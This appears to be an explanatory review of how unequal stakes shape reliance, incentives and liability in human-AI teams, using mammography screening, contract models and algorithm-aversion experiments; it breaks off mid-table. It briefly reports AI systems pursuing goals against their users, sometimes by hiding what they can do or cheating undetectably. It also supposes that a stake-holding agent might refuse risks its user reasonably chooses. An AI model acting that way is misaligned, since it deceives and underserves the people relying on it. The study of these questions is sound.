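# Unequal stakes in human-AI teams: how payoffs shape risk-taking, reliance and coordination

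## What it means for one partner to have nothing at stake

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system working on the same decision. Usually the system recommends and the person decides, though people also leave some decisions entirely to the system. Such teams now read medical scans, assess loan applications and choose investments. The partners differ in skill, and only the person can lose money, health, a job or a reputation through an error. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study how this inequality affects the team's decisions.

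In German breast cancer screening, for example, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to call her back for more tests. From July 2021 to February 2023, radiologists at twelve screening sites could use AI software from the Berlin company Vara. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 461,818 women. (At least one author is affiliated with Vara.) For 260,739 of the women, at least one radiologist read the images with the software. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the model's score was above a set threshold, the software's "safety net" showed an alert with the suspect region marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. Radiologists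 accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156.

If one of those rejections was a mistake, the woman bears most of the harm, because her tumour goes untreated. The radiologist may face a lawsuit, and *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imagers in which over 52% of respondents were troubled by that prospect. The patient can also sue the hospital that employs the radiologist. The developer may lose customers, and according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, an EU directive makes manufacturers of defective software liable for the injuries it causes if the product reaches the market after 9 December 2026. The model loses nothing, whether the mistake is rejecting a correct alert or accepting a false one. Accepting a false alert does different and usually lesser harm to the people involved: the woman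 goes through anxiety and perhaps a biopsy, the screening programme pays for the tests, and the radiologists spend time on a healthy patient.

A party's stakes are what it can gain or lose from a decision: money, health, legal liability or reputation. Its payoff exposure is the share of the decision's gains and losses that falls on it. In the team that reads the mammogram, the radiologist has partial exposure and the model has none.

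### Objectives, consequences and representation

Having an objective, bearing a consequence, and acting for someone who bears it are three different things. The fact that a model has nothing to lose therefore does not show that it is indifferent to the outcome or that it will be careless.

An objective is whatever a system's training or instructions lead it to maximise. Vara's models have objectives. The developers trained them on more than two million images to give each examination a score between 0 and 1. They tuned one model for high sensitivity, so that it would miss few cancers, and used it to tag examinations as normal. They tuned another for high specificity, so that it would raise few false alarms, and used it for the safety net. They then set the thresholds so that about 60% of examinations would get the normal tag and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. Lowering the safety-net threshold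 would produce more alerts, which would catch some further cancers but also alarm more healthy women. The threshold therefore sets how many false alarms to tolerate for each cancer found, roughly as fear of a lawsuit might for a radiologist. Changing it would change the model's behaviour a great deal, but the model would still have nothing at stake.

To bear a consequence is to be better or worse off once the outcome is known. Errors in training change a model's parameters, which could count as a consequence, but the model makes those errors on labelled images before any patient is involved. Vara updated its models three times during the study without using study data, so a cancer missed in the study did not change any parameters. Even if a developer retrains a model on live results, the model loses no money, liberty or standing.

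*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) sets out the standard version of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which an agent does the work and a principal collects the reward. If the principal cannot observe effort directly, the agent has reason to cut corners, a problem known as moral hazard. It arises because the agent has a stake of its own, since effort is a burden to the agent. A model has no free time to protect, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that designers can aim to build agents with no incentive to shirk. A partner without stakes may therefore serve a patient or client better than a partner with the wrong ones, such as a financial adviser who recommends whatever pays the largest bonus.

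An AI system may also serve its user worse, even if it has nothing to lose. AI systems take goals from several sources, some of which conflict. *Teaming Up with AI* describes systems that pursued one goal at the expense of their user's, in some cases by hiding what they could do. *An Economy of AI Agents* adds that such agents might cheat in ways people cannot detect.

An AI has no stakes in the sense that it does not bear the consequences of what the team does. Its behavior depends on its objective and on how well that objective reflects the interests of the people who do bear them, so a system with nothing at stake can be very cautious or reckless.

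### Two claims about the inequality

The claim about risk-taking is that an agent with nothing to lose takes different risks from one that suffers for its own mistakes, and that people may take different risks when they play or work beside it. An agent with nothing at stake could behave in almost any way, so the claim can only be tested by observing what systems and their partners choose.

The under-use claim holds that people use AI too little when much is at stake. The usual explanation is that they expect more blame for an error made by following a machine than for the same error made alone. This is plausible, but incentives can also encourage people to follow AI. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a Shenzhen hospital with a written rule that makes clinicians liable for harm resulting from overriding a correct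 AI recommendation. This gives clinicians who fear liability some reason to go along with the AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) starts from the premise that using AI advice is effortless while thinking independently takes effort, so ordinary incentives push people to use AI too much. If so, higher stakes might bring use down to about the right level.

"Too little" and "too much" presuppose a right amount, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure it.

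### Reliance and its errors

Reliance means following an AI's advice or handing it the decision. Reliance is a behavior, and people's stated trust is a poor measure of it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that taking the advice is the best option. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong or when one's own judgment would have been better. Under-reliance is rejecting the AI when it is right or better than one's own judgment.

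To observe these errors, researchers mostly use a judge-advisor design, in which a person answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether a person who agrees with the AI changed their mind or already thought the same. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers, 20 of which used a sequence of this kind. Vara's safety net also follows this sequence, but the "normal" tag does not, because radiologists can see it in their worklist before they read the images.

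If every answer is either right or wrong, the three steps can combine in eight ways. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the initial answer and the advice coincide, because there reliance leaves no trace. From the rest they build two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
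- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. For example, a hypothetical radiologist reads 20 mammograms and labels each one "suspicious" or "not suspicious".

| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | What the radiologist did | Right at the end |
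|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 9 | kept the answer in all 9 | 9 |
| wrong | wrong | 2 | kept the answer in both | 0 |
| wrong | right | 5 | switched in 3 | 3 |
| right | wrong | 4 | kept the answer in 3 | 3 |

Her RAIR is 3/5, or 0.60, and her RSR is 3/4, or 0.75. Alone, she would have got 13 cases right and the AI 14, but together they got 15. Schemmer and colleagues propose calling reliance appropriate when the team scores higher than either partner would alone.

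*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) reports the two ratios and a simpler measure of over-reliance: the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the person's final answer was also wrong. In our radiologist's 20 cases, the AI was wrong in 6, and her final answer was wrong in 3 of those, or 50%. But in two of those three, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice. She started with the right answer in four of the six cases and switched to the wrong one in only one of them, or 25%. Two experiments that report "over-reliance" can therefore be measuring different things.

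The ratios don't account for the stakes of each error, so a missed cancer counts the same as a needless recall. A radiologist who accepts nearly every alert will have a poor RSR but may still be doing the right thing for her patients.

### Why a usage rate cannot show under-reliance

The hypothetical radiologist followed the AI in 4 of the 9 cases where they disagreed. We can tell almost nothing from that number alone about how well she used it. The AI was wrong in 4 of the 9 cases, so she would have got none right if those were the 4 where she followed it, and 8 right if she had followed it only where it was correct.

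Now suppose she cannot tell good advice from bad, and follows the AI in a share *f* of disagreements regardless. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. On a yes-or-no question one of the two must be right, so her accuracy on the disputed cases is

*fq* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*).

If higher stakes cut her reliance on the AI, *f*, from 0.6 to 0.2, her accuracy falls from 0.56 to 0.32 with a good AI (*q* = 0.8) but rises from 0.44 to 0.68 with a poor one (*q* = 0.2). In general, each percentage point of lost reliance changes accuracy by 1 − 2*q* points, which is a gain whenever the AI is right in fewer than half of the disagreements. The same algebra gives a rule that Schemmer and colleagues adopt from automation research: if people cannot detect an AI's errors, they should always follow one that is better than they are on average, and never follow one that is worse.

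These measures are easy to misread, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows. Participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier. In the group that saw the advice without explanations, participants who were wrong at first switched to right advice about 30% of the time (RAIR), which the researchers read as severe under-reliance. Participants who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice about 72% of the time (RSR), which the researchers read as a good ability to tell when the advice was wrong. But that means they switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. This looks more like a general reluctance to switch than discernment, and it isn't clear that the reluctance was a mistake. The researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, while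 this group scored 55.5% before seeing any advice and 53.9% after. On average, these participants would have done slightly better if they had ignored the AI.

They also had no information about how accurate it was. Irlenbusch (2026), surveying economic experiments in *Human Trust in AI*, defines under-reliance as rejecting useful AI despite credible evidence that it performs well. By that definition, a low RAIR among people without such evidence does not count as under-reliance. Irlenbusch also warns against inferring good or bad reliance from use alone, and notes that some people refuse AI on principle, for example out of concern for human agency or dignity.

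In the German screening data the missing piece is the truth about the rejected alerts. Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw. If the 1,156 rejected alerts concealed no cancers at all, RAIR for the safety net was a perfect 1. If they concealed cancers at the same rate as the accepted ones, there were about 219 more, and RAIR was 0.48. Eisemann and colleagues state plainly that nobody yet knows whether the rejections were correct, and leave the question to a follow-up after two to three years. What they can show is that disregarding the AI sometimes paid: radiologists sent 8,032 examinations to conference in spite of a "normal" tag, and 20 of those women turned out to have cancer. (The price was 1,905 recalls.)

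The same study shows how usage figures can mislead about motives. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then went back to their old software for the rest, which were more likely to show cancer. Radiologists and the vendor attributed this to practical problems with the viewer, although the under-use claim predicts the same pattern. For part of the study the viewer could not enlarge all four images at once, and annotations did not display well in conference when colleagues had used different software.

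### Where the evidence comes from

Formal models calculate what a rational person would do when only the human bears the consequences of mistakes. Experiments change one feature at a time: how serious the decision sounds and who takes the blame, how much money a participant can win or lose, the rule that links pay to performance, or what a machine player earns. Other experiments have people and AI agents play games of risk and coordination. Less evidence comes from workplaces and live competition.

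Researchers in a laboratory can record the first answer and know the correct one, but the stakes are small. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct answer, at most €1.92 on top of a fixed €5.83. Of the 22 papers in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 relied on lay participants or crowd workers. In workplaces the stakes are real, but researchers tend to lack either the first answer or the correct one.

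## What models predict when only the human pays for mistakes

Both claims about unequal stakes are about incentives. Formal models of those incentives leave out much of what influences people's behavior, but they show which conditions a prediction requires.

### A rule for accepting advice

*When Thinking Pays Off* assumes that thinking takes effort and accepting advice does not, and builds a decision rule from that premise. A person sees an AI's recommendation and either accepts it or solves the case alone. She receives a reward γ for a correct decision and a penalty β for a wrong one. Solving the case alone also takes λ in time and attention, whether or not she gets it right. She knows both the probability P_AI that the AI is right and the probability P_H that she is right when she works alone.

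On average, accepting is worth

P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI)β = P_AI(γ + β) − β,

and solving is worth

P_H γ − (1 − P_H)β − λ = P_H(γ + β) − β − λ.

The −β appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing what remains by γ + β shows that she accepts the AI's answer if

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

The last term is how much accuracy she will give up to save herself the work. With γ = β = 1 and λ = 0.1, it is 0.05, so someone who would be right 80% of the time alone accepts an AI that is right 76% of the time. This is over-reliance, even though she correctly judges the AI to be less accurate than she is.

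If the reward and penalty both rise to 10 while the effort stays the same, the term shrinks to 0.005, and she rejects any AI that is right less than 79.5% of the time. However high the stakes go, the threshold never rises above her own accuracy, so she never rejects an AI that is better than she is. The model therefore supports only half of the under-use claim. It predicts that people use AI less when more is at stake, but only by reducing over-reliance.

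The stakes in this rule are the person's own, which may be a small part of the total. A radiologist who bears a tenth of the consequences of a decision has the same incentive to think as someone who bears all the consequences of a decision a tenth as important. This helps to explain why *When Thinking Pays Off* lists medical diagnosis and legal review among the fields where over-reliance is most worrying, despite the high stakes. Large caseloads make it harder to put effort into each case, and workers' incentives may not reflect the value of their independent judgment.

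Whether over-reliance is a problem also depends on who is exposed to the mistakes. In the example, accepting the weaker AI loses the person 0.08 on average (four percentage points of accuracy times stakes of 2) and saves her 0.1 in effort. If nobody else is affected, she has chosen well. If she is a radiologist, the same choice is bad for her patient, who suffers from the errors and gains nothing from the effort she saves.

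The remedy in *When Thinking Pays Off* is a bonus θ for solving a case alone and getting it right, which changes the threshold to P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β). A bonus of λ/P_H, or 0.125 for our 80% accurate person, exactly removes the bias towards the AI. Doubling it would make her reject any AI that is right less than 85% of the time, which is under-reliance. (The accompanying experiment tested two such bonuses.)

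The rule leaves out a common third option, checking the AI's answer rather than starting from scratch. Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who decides whether to delegate a task to an AI and how much effort to spend verifying the result. In their model, tiny differences in how well people can verify lead to sharply different behavior. AI can then improve the work of good checkers while making the work of others worse.

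### When blame grows with the stakes

The usual explanation for under-use is blame, but the published rule has no term for blame. The following extension adds one as an illustration, using made-up numbers. It is not a result from the literature.

Let κ be the blame cost, the extra penalty a person expects for an error made by following the AI. Let *s* multiply everything except effort, so that *s* = 10 means ten times the reward, penalty and blame for the same amount of work. Accepting is now worth *s*[P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI)(β + κ)], and solving is worth *s*[P_H γ − (1 − P_H)β] − λ. Dividing by *s* and rearranging, she accepts if

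(P_AI − P_H)(γ + β) ≥ κ(1 − P_AI) − λ/*s*.

The left side is the value to her of the AI's extra accuracy, and the right side is the blame she expects minus the effort she saves.

Suppose γ = β = 1, κ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, and the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 76%. The AI's extra accuracy is worth 0.04 × 2 = 0.08, and the expected blame is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. At *s* = 1, the saved effort is worth 0.1, so the right side is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 and she accepts. At *s* = 10, the saved effort is worth only 0.01, so the right side is 0.09. This exceeds 0.08, so she rejects the AI even though she knows it is more accurate than she is.

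The table shows the least accurate AI that she would accept under three assumptions about blame. Any figure above her own 76% means under-reliance.

| Stakes | No blame | Blame fixed at 0.5 | Blame grows with the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 71.0% | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| × 5 | 75.0% | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| × 10 | 75.5% | 76.1% | 80.4% |
| Extremely high | 76.0% | 76.0% | 80.8% |

Fixed blame causes a little under-reliance at low stakes, and raising the stakes removes it because the penalty shrinks relative to the value of being right. Under-reliance gets worse only in the last column. So if a person judges her own accuracy and the AI's correctly, higher stakes cause under-reliance only when some penalty for using the AI, such as blame, grows with them. Participants might have such a reason to under-use AI if an experiment describes a grave decision they will have to answer for, but not if it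 only pays them more for correct answers and nobody is there to blame them.

Under a rule like the Shenzhen hospital's, clinicians face an extra penalty for not following the AI. If that penalty grows with the stakes, they have reason to follow an AI that is worse than they are, even in the most serious cases.

Overconfidence can also cause under-reliance, even without blame. Suppose the same person is right 76% of the time but believes the figure is 83%. At *s* = 1 she still accepts the 80% accurate AI, because she wants to save effort and will use any AI that is at least 78% accurate. At *s* = 10 her threshold is 82.5%, so she rejects it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. If use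 of the AI falls as stakes rise, the cause could therefore be blame, overconfidence or less over-reliance.

### The human-AI contracting paradox

An employer who wants staff to check an AI's work can tie their pay to accuracy. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argued that this becomes more expensive as the AI gets better, a problem they called the human-AI contracting paradox. When the AI rarely fails, staff who never check its output still have a nearly perfect record.

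Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. It rests on several assumptions:

- The AI errs with a known probability *p*, and the worker's effort matters only when it does.
- The employer cannot observe effort and pays according to whether the final answers are correct.
- The worker cares only about pay and effort.
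- Pay can never fall below zero.

In the simplest case, the worker's effort *e*, which runs from 0 to 1, is her probability of catching an AI error, and it costs her *e*²/2. The employer pays *R* for each correct answer, and the AI errs with probability *p*. A little more effort raises her expected pay at a rate of *pR* and her effort cost at a rate of *e*, so she stops where *e* = *pR*. To get her to catch 80% of errors, the employer must set *R* at 0.8/*p*. That is 8 if the AI errs once in ten cases, 80 if it errs once in a hundred, and 800 if it errs once in a thousand. At all three error rates, the effort costs her only 0.32 per case. With an error rate of one in a hundred, she would earn an average of 79.20 per case for passing on the AI's answers unread, and the employer must add enough to that to make checking worthwhile.

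Yin and colleagues prove that under any linear scheme, including random spot checks, expected pay must rise at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Under nonlinear schemes, such as bonuses for a near-perfect record, the required pay still grows without limit as the error rate *p* falls, but the proven lower bound is much weaker. For a risk-neutral worker, this bound rises with the logarithm of 1/*p*, so it only triples as the error rate falls from one in ten to one in a thousand. It remains unclear how bad the paradox is under a well-designed nonlinear scheme.

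The paradox arises in large part because pay has a floor. Suppose the employer could pay 0.48 per case and fine the worker 80 for each error she missed. With an AI that errs once in a hundred cases, she would again choose to catch 80% of errors. Her expected fine would be 0.16 per case, leaving her 0.32, just enough to cover her effort. The employer would pay about 0.32 per case on average, rather than nearly 80. But few people would accept a job with a possible fine of more than 160 times the fee, and many could not pay it. The paradox is therefore most severe when the employer can reward checkers but not punish them. A doctor who fears a ruinous lawsuit already faces something like the fine, and may check carefully without a bonus.

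Other models follow the same logic. In an earlier model from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, which can make the combined work of human and AI worse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) shows that better AI can raise what finance firms must pay workers, because an investment becomes more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks.

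In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) assume instead that AI reduces the effort of careless work more than that of careful work. In their model, careful work always succeeds and careless work sometimes does. Suppose careless work succeeds 80% of the time, and the worker's effort, measured in units of pay, is 3 for careful work and 2 for careless work. If the firm pays only for success, it gets careful work only when the wage *w* satisfies *w* − 3 ≥ 0.8*w* − 2, so it must pay at least 5. If AI cuts the effort to 2.5 and 1, that minimum rises to 7.5. The firm may then give up on careful work and offer a low-paid job instead. If each success is worth 22 to the firm, its profit falls from 17 before AI to 16.6, and the worker loses her surplus of 2. Fahn and colleagues find that workers who can adopt AI on their own sometimes do so even when both they and the firm end up worse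 off.

According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms facing the contracting paradox may delay adopting advanced AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Letting the AI work alone is sometimes the right choice, since checking is worth less when errors are rare. The paradox matters most where errors are rare but very damaging.

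The simple model shows why the summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose an AI errs in 1% of cases overall, but all its errors fall within a recognisable 5% of cases, where it is wrong 20% of the time. The employer can pay for accuracy on those cases alone. The reward needed there is 0.8/0.2 = 4, or about 0.19 per case averaged across the whole workload.

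Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors in a small share of the AI's answers and pay the worker a bonus for each one corrected. With errors planted in 5% of cases and a bonus of 16, the worker in the simple model again catches 80% of errors, at an average cost of 0.64 per case, however rare the AI's natural errors are. The scheme fails if workers can recognise planted errors without checking, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI has made before. A hospital would also have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient. The tests used existing survey and protein data and assumed that workers behave as the model predicts, so it is still unknown how real workers would respond.

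### Can an AI take risks at other people's expense?

Economists have long studied people and companies that do not bear their full losses. Limited liability is the legal rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested. It encourages risk shifting, which means choosing a gamble because someone else will cover the loss. For example, a trader might keep 10% of her profits and pay for none of her losses. A bet with equal chances of winning $100 and losing $150 loses $25 on average, but it earns her an average of $5.

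The judgment-proof problem arises when someone cannot pay for the harm they might cause, and so takes too little care. Say a company with $100,000 in assets could cause a $10 million accident. Spending $3,000 on a precaution would lower the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.9%, which prevents $10,000 of expected harm. But the company can lose at most $100,000, so the precaution saves it only $100 in expected losses, and it doesn't buy it.

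Limited liability encourages bigger risks only in an agent that can gain from them. The trader gambles because she keeps a share of the winnings. An AI that gets no share of gains or losses is no better off whether it takes the bet or turns it down, so having no assets does not make it an extreme case of either problem.

The analogy works better for a model's training objective. If developers award a model a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", it scores best by always guessing, much as the trader does best by always betting. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the model's expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. Experiments are needed to find out what attitude to risk current language models have learned in training.

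In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt doubts that ordinary pay and penalties would work on AI agents, and quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey: "robots don't necessarily care about money". Kolt adds that these tools address motivation, but AI agents often fail because they lack competence. For example, the threat of a fine will not improve a customer-service agent that misstates a company's policy when asked an unfamiliar question.

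*Teaming Up with AI* takes the opposite view and models AI agents as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of the work, though it acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it. As preliminary evidence, it cites a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on complex engineering tasks. The tool's creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and setting its default effort to medium. These changes reduced computing costs but gave users worse results. But people at Anthropic made them, so the episode is better evidence that providers respond to costs than that models do.

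Companies that build or deploy AI can shift risk to customers or strangers, who bear some of the harm while the deployer keeps the savings from automation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models deployers who bear only a fraction of the harm their systems cause. Each deployer pays for verification only until another check would cost it more than it would save it, so it checks less than would be best if harm to others were counted. The amount of checking approaches zero as the deployer's share of the harm does.

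### Making companies bear the loss

To correct this, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends mandatory insurance and strict liability, under which a deployer pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. Insurance lets victims collect even when a company could not pay the damages itself, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. But it restores the incentive to take care only if insurers charge careless companies more.

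It is less clear which company should pay. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) reports that many scholars favor strict product liability for the AI's provider, partly because it is hard to trace what went wrong inside an opaque system. Providers may resist because they cannot foresee every way customers will use their products. The paper suggests that providers and users divide liability by contract. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would assign responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. For example, the provider would be responsible if an agent exceeded its instructions, and the user would be responsible for knowingly overriding a required warning.

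The acceptance rule shows why it matters that users bear some of the loss. The person who is right 80% of the time alone, with γ = β = 1 and λ = 0.1, normally rejects any AI that is less than 75% accurate. If the provider fully compensated her for the penalty whenever the AI misled her, accepting its answer would be worth P_AI, while solving the case herself would still be worth 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5. She would then accept any AI that was right at least half the time. Liability that makes the provider more careful can therefore also reduce the user's care. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, study how to share liability when the behavior of both parties matters. In their model, the manufacturer chooses the AI's accuracy and price, and the user decides whether to buy it and how much effort to make.

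Other proposals collect the money in advance. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes an "Agentic Risk Standard", which would hold an agent's fee in escrow until someone has evaluated the work. Before an agent moved a customer's money, the provider would post collateral, and the customer could buy extra cover from an underwriter. This resembles the performance bonds that building contractors provide in case they fail to finish a project.

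*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a deployer forfeit its bond if its agent causes verified harm. The deployer's liability would be capped at the bond if the agent had stayed within its authorised limits, and unlimited otherwise. The cap gives companies a reason to join the scheme, but it also brings back limited liability for authorised actions. A deployer with a $1 million bond would have no financial reason under the scheme to treat $10 million of harm from those actions as worse than $1 million.

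A contract can also reward good work rather than punish harm. *Teaming Up with AI* notes that paying per token, the unit of text a model processes, encourages wordy answers, while a flat subscription encourages answers that are cheap to produce. In its experiment, a provider could route each task to one of three older OpenAI models without telling the user which, and the user wanted the best and most expensive one. The contract used answer length as a free signal of quality. It paid $0.03 for a long answer and had a stronger model assess a short one, paying $0.47 if the assessment was favorable. This left the user 14% better off than the best contract based on length alone. The experiment calculated the best contract from data on model outputs and did not test whether a real provider would change its behavior.

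### Giving the AI something to lose

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the AI itself should also be liable, because liability for humans alone is not enough even if courts can find the responsible person and that person can pay. They compare human-only liability to a legal system that could punish Walmart for a murder committed by an employee but could not punish the employee. Managers cannot foresee or monitor everything their staff do, but the employee could prevent the crime by not committing it. They expect the same problem with AI agents, which make many decisions that no human reviews.

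Arbel and colleagues' solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so the threat of losing them through a lawsuit should deter it. This requires the AI to have fairly stable goals and to plan ahead, but they stress that it doesn't require consciousness or feelings. They expect A-corps to develop these traits over time, because those run by AIs with conflicting goals would waste their resources and fail.

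*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) finds a precedent in Roman law. A slaveholder could let an enslaved person trade with a fund called the *peculium*, and was liable only up to the fund's value. The modern equivalent would be capital or insurance registered to an AI agent to cover the damage it might do.

A deposit may be especially useful when an AI can easily change its identity, because an agent that can reappear under a new name has less reputation to lose by cheating than a human trader does. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models a stake tied to the amount of business an agent handles, which raises the cost of cheating. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing credits and forfeit them if they break a contract, though it leaves the details to future work. Some of the infrastructure already exists. *Tempting the Agent* reports that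 the x402 protocol has let software agents pay for data and computing with digital currency since May 2025, and that a February 2026 proposal for Ethereum set out a standard way to hold payment for a job in escrow.

*Governing AI Agents* warns that programming an AI to care about its own resources could create the conflicts of interest that the law of agency exists to control. An assistant that wanted to protect its deposit might refuse a risk that its user had good reason to take. Arbel and colleagues would reply that AI agents already pursue their own goals, which no one fully controls, so the law should have at least some leverage over the agents. The disagreement is largely about how far AI agents do pursue their own goals. If they mostly fail through incompetence instead, giving them property adds a conflict of interest and prevents few errors.

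The size of the stake also matters, because a small stake could give an AI a reason to shift risk onto others. An AI with no stake has no such reason because it cannot profit from its gambles, but an A-corp can. Suppose an A-corp with $10,000 in assets can take a gamble with equal chances of earning $100,000 and of causing $150,000 in damage. It can lose only its $10,000, so it expects to gain $45,000, while the gamble costs everyone combined $25,000 on average. It would refuse only if it had more than $100,000 to lose. Requiring enough capital or insurance would help, as would making the human owners pay, which Arbel and colleagues would allow where the owners could reasonably have prevented the harm.

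## Experiments that describe a decision as grave or assign blame for it

In the model with a blame cost, higher stakes cause people to under-use AI only if the blame for following it grows with the stakes. Yet the most direct evidence that people under-use AI when the stakes are high comes from an experiment in which nobody blamed the participants and everyone could win the same amount of money.

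### The "tragedy" of algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion means choosing a human's judgment over an algorithm's despite knowing that the algorithm does at least as well. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues tested whether this aversion depends on how serious a decision is. In November 2020 they asked 143 students at a German university of applied sciences to play a businessperson offering a service to customers. Each student chose either specialised software or human experts to carry out the service. The software would succeed 70% of the time and the experts 60%.

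Each student saw one of six services and chose either software or experts to carry it out. Three of the services could do serious harm if they failed: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The other three were matching people on a dating site, choosing recipes for subscription boxes and forecasting the weather. Every student received €2, plus €4 if the service succeeded. They drew a card from a pack of ten to determine whether it did. Seven of the cards were winners if they had chosen the software, and six if they had chosen the experts. Choosing the experts therefore cost students 40 cents on average, whatever the service. The researchers excluded anyone who twice failed a test on the rules.

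In the grave cases, 49.3% of the students chose the human experts, compared with 29.2% in the trivial ones. Before choosing, the students rated the gravity of their case from 0 to 10, and each extra point lowered the probability of choosing the software by 3.9 percentage points. Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people usually think harder about important decisions and so should notice that the software had better odds. They call the result a tragedy because people turned down the better option most often when failure would do the most damage.

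The students' choices gave the grave services an average success rate of 65.1%, against 67.1% for the trivial ones and 70% if everyone had chosen the software. If real businesses chose in the same way, the additional aversion to software would cause about one extra failure in every fifty grave cases. This estimate is rough because the sample was small. The true difference between the two groups in how often they chose the software could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 percentage points.

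### What the students may have doubted

The students could see the cards, so they had no financial reason to doubt the stated odds, and their pay did not depend on whether real software reads MRI scans better than a doctor. But someone who takes the role of a businessperson seriously may also draw on beliefs about the real service. Filiz and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms were already well established in weather forecasting and much less so in driving. When they regrouped the six services by how mature the technology was, students again chose the software more often for the mature technologies. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the split by gravity.

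With only six services, these explanations are hard to separate. Filiz and colleagues tried all ten ways of dividing the services into two groups of three, and the split by gravity produced the clearest difference. An earlier version of the paper, *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* (2021), already used that split, which suggests that they did not choose it for its result. Even so, driving, scans and criminal files differ from dating, recipes and weather in many ways besides gravity.

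The students' own ratings do not solve this. The students rated recipes 7.9 out of 10 for gravity, not far below criminal case files at 8.7, so they may have understood the question differently from the researchers. Filiz and colleagues argue that their regression avoids the problem because it uses each student's rating regardless of the service. But the ratings depend heavily on the service, so distrust of driverless cars would look like an effect of gravity. The researchers recommend a cleaner test that would keep the service the same and vary the gravity, for example by comparing a scan for a life-threatening illness with a scan for a minor one.

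A success rate also leaves out how bad the failures are. A driving service that crashes on 30% of trips is worse than one that arrives late on 40%. A student who worried about this had a sensible reason to prefer human drivers, but the worry would hardly arise with recipes.

Finally, none of the harm was real. A student who chose doctors over software put no patient at risk, and 40 cents is a low price for expressing the view that people should read scans. Earlier studies that only described the consequences had mixed results. According to Filiz and colleagues, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that distrust of algorithms varied with the task, while Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova varied how badly an algorithm's error hurt someone and found no effect. Filiz and colleagues guessed that doubling the €4 prize would not change their own result much, but they did not test it. (Johnson's experiment,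 covered in the next section, combines framing with money.)

### When the consequences are real

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) compared imaginary consequences with real ones. Participants chose between two donations that the researchers would make in their name: $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could instead hand the decision over, some to an AI and others to a randomly drawn participant, but they would then never learn which charity got the money. The researchers carried out about one decision in ten. The participants' own pay did not depend on the choice, so only the children had anything at stake.

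In the first experiment, with 800 participants who were mostly students, 17% handed the decision to the AI and 6.75% to another person. In the second, which used representative samples of German and US adults, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Some participants in the second experiment knew that no donation would follow:

| Who could take over the decision | Handed over, imaginary donation | Handed over, real donation |
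|---|---|---|
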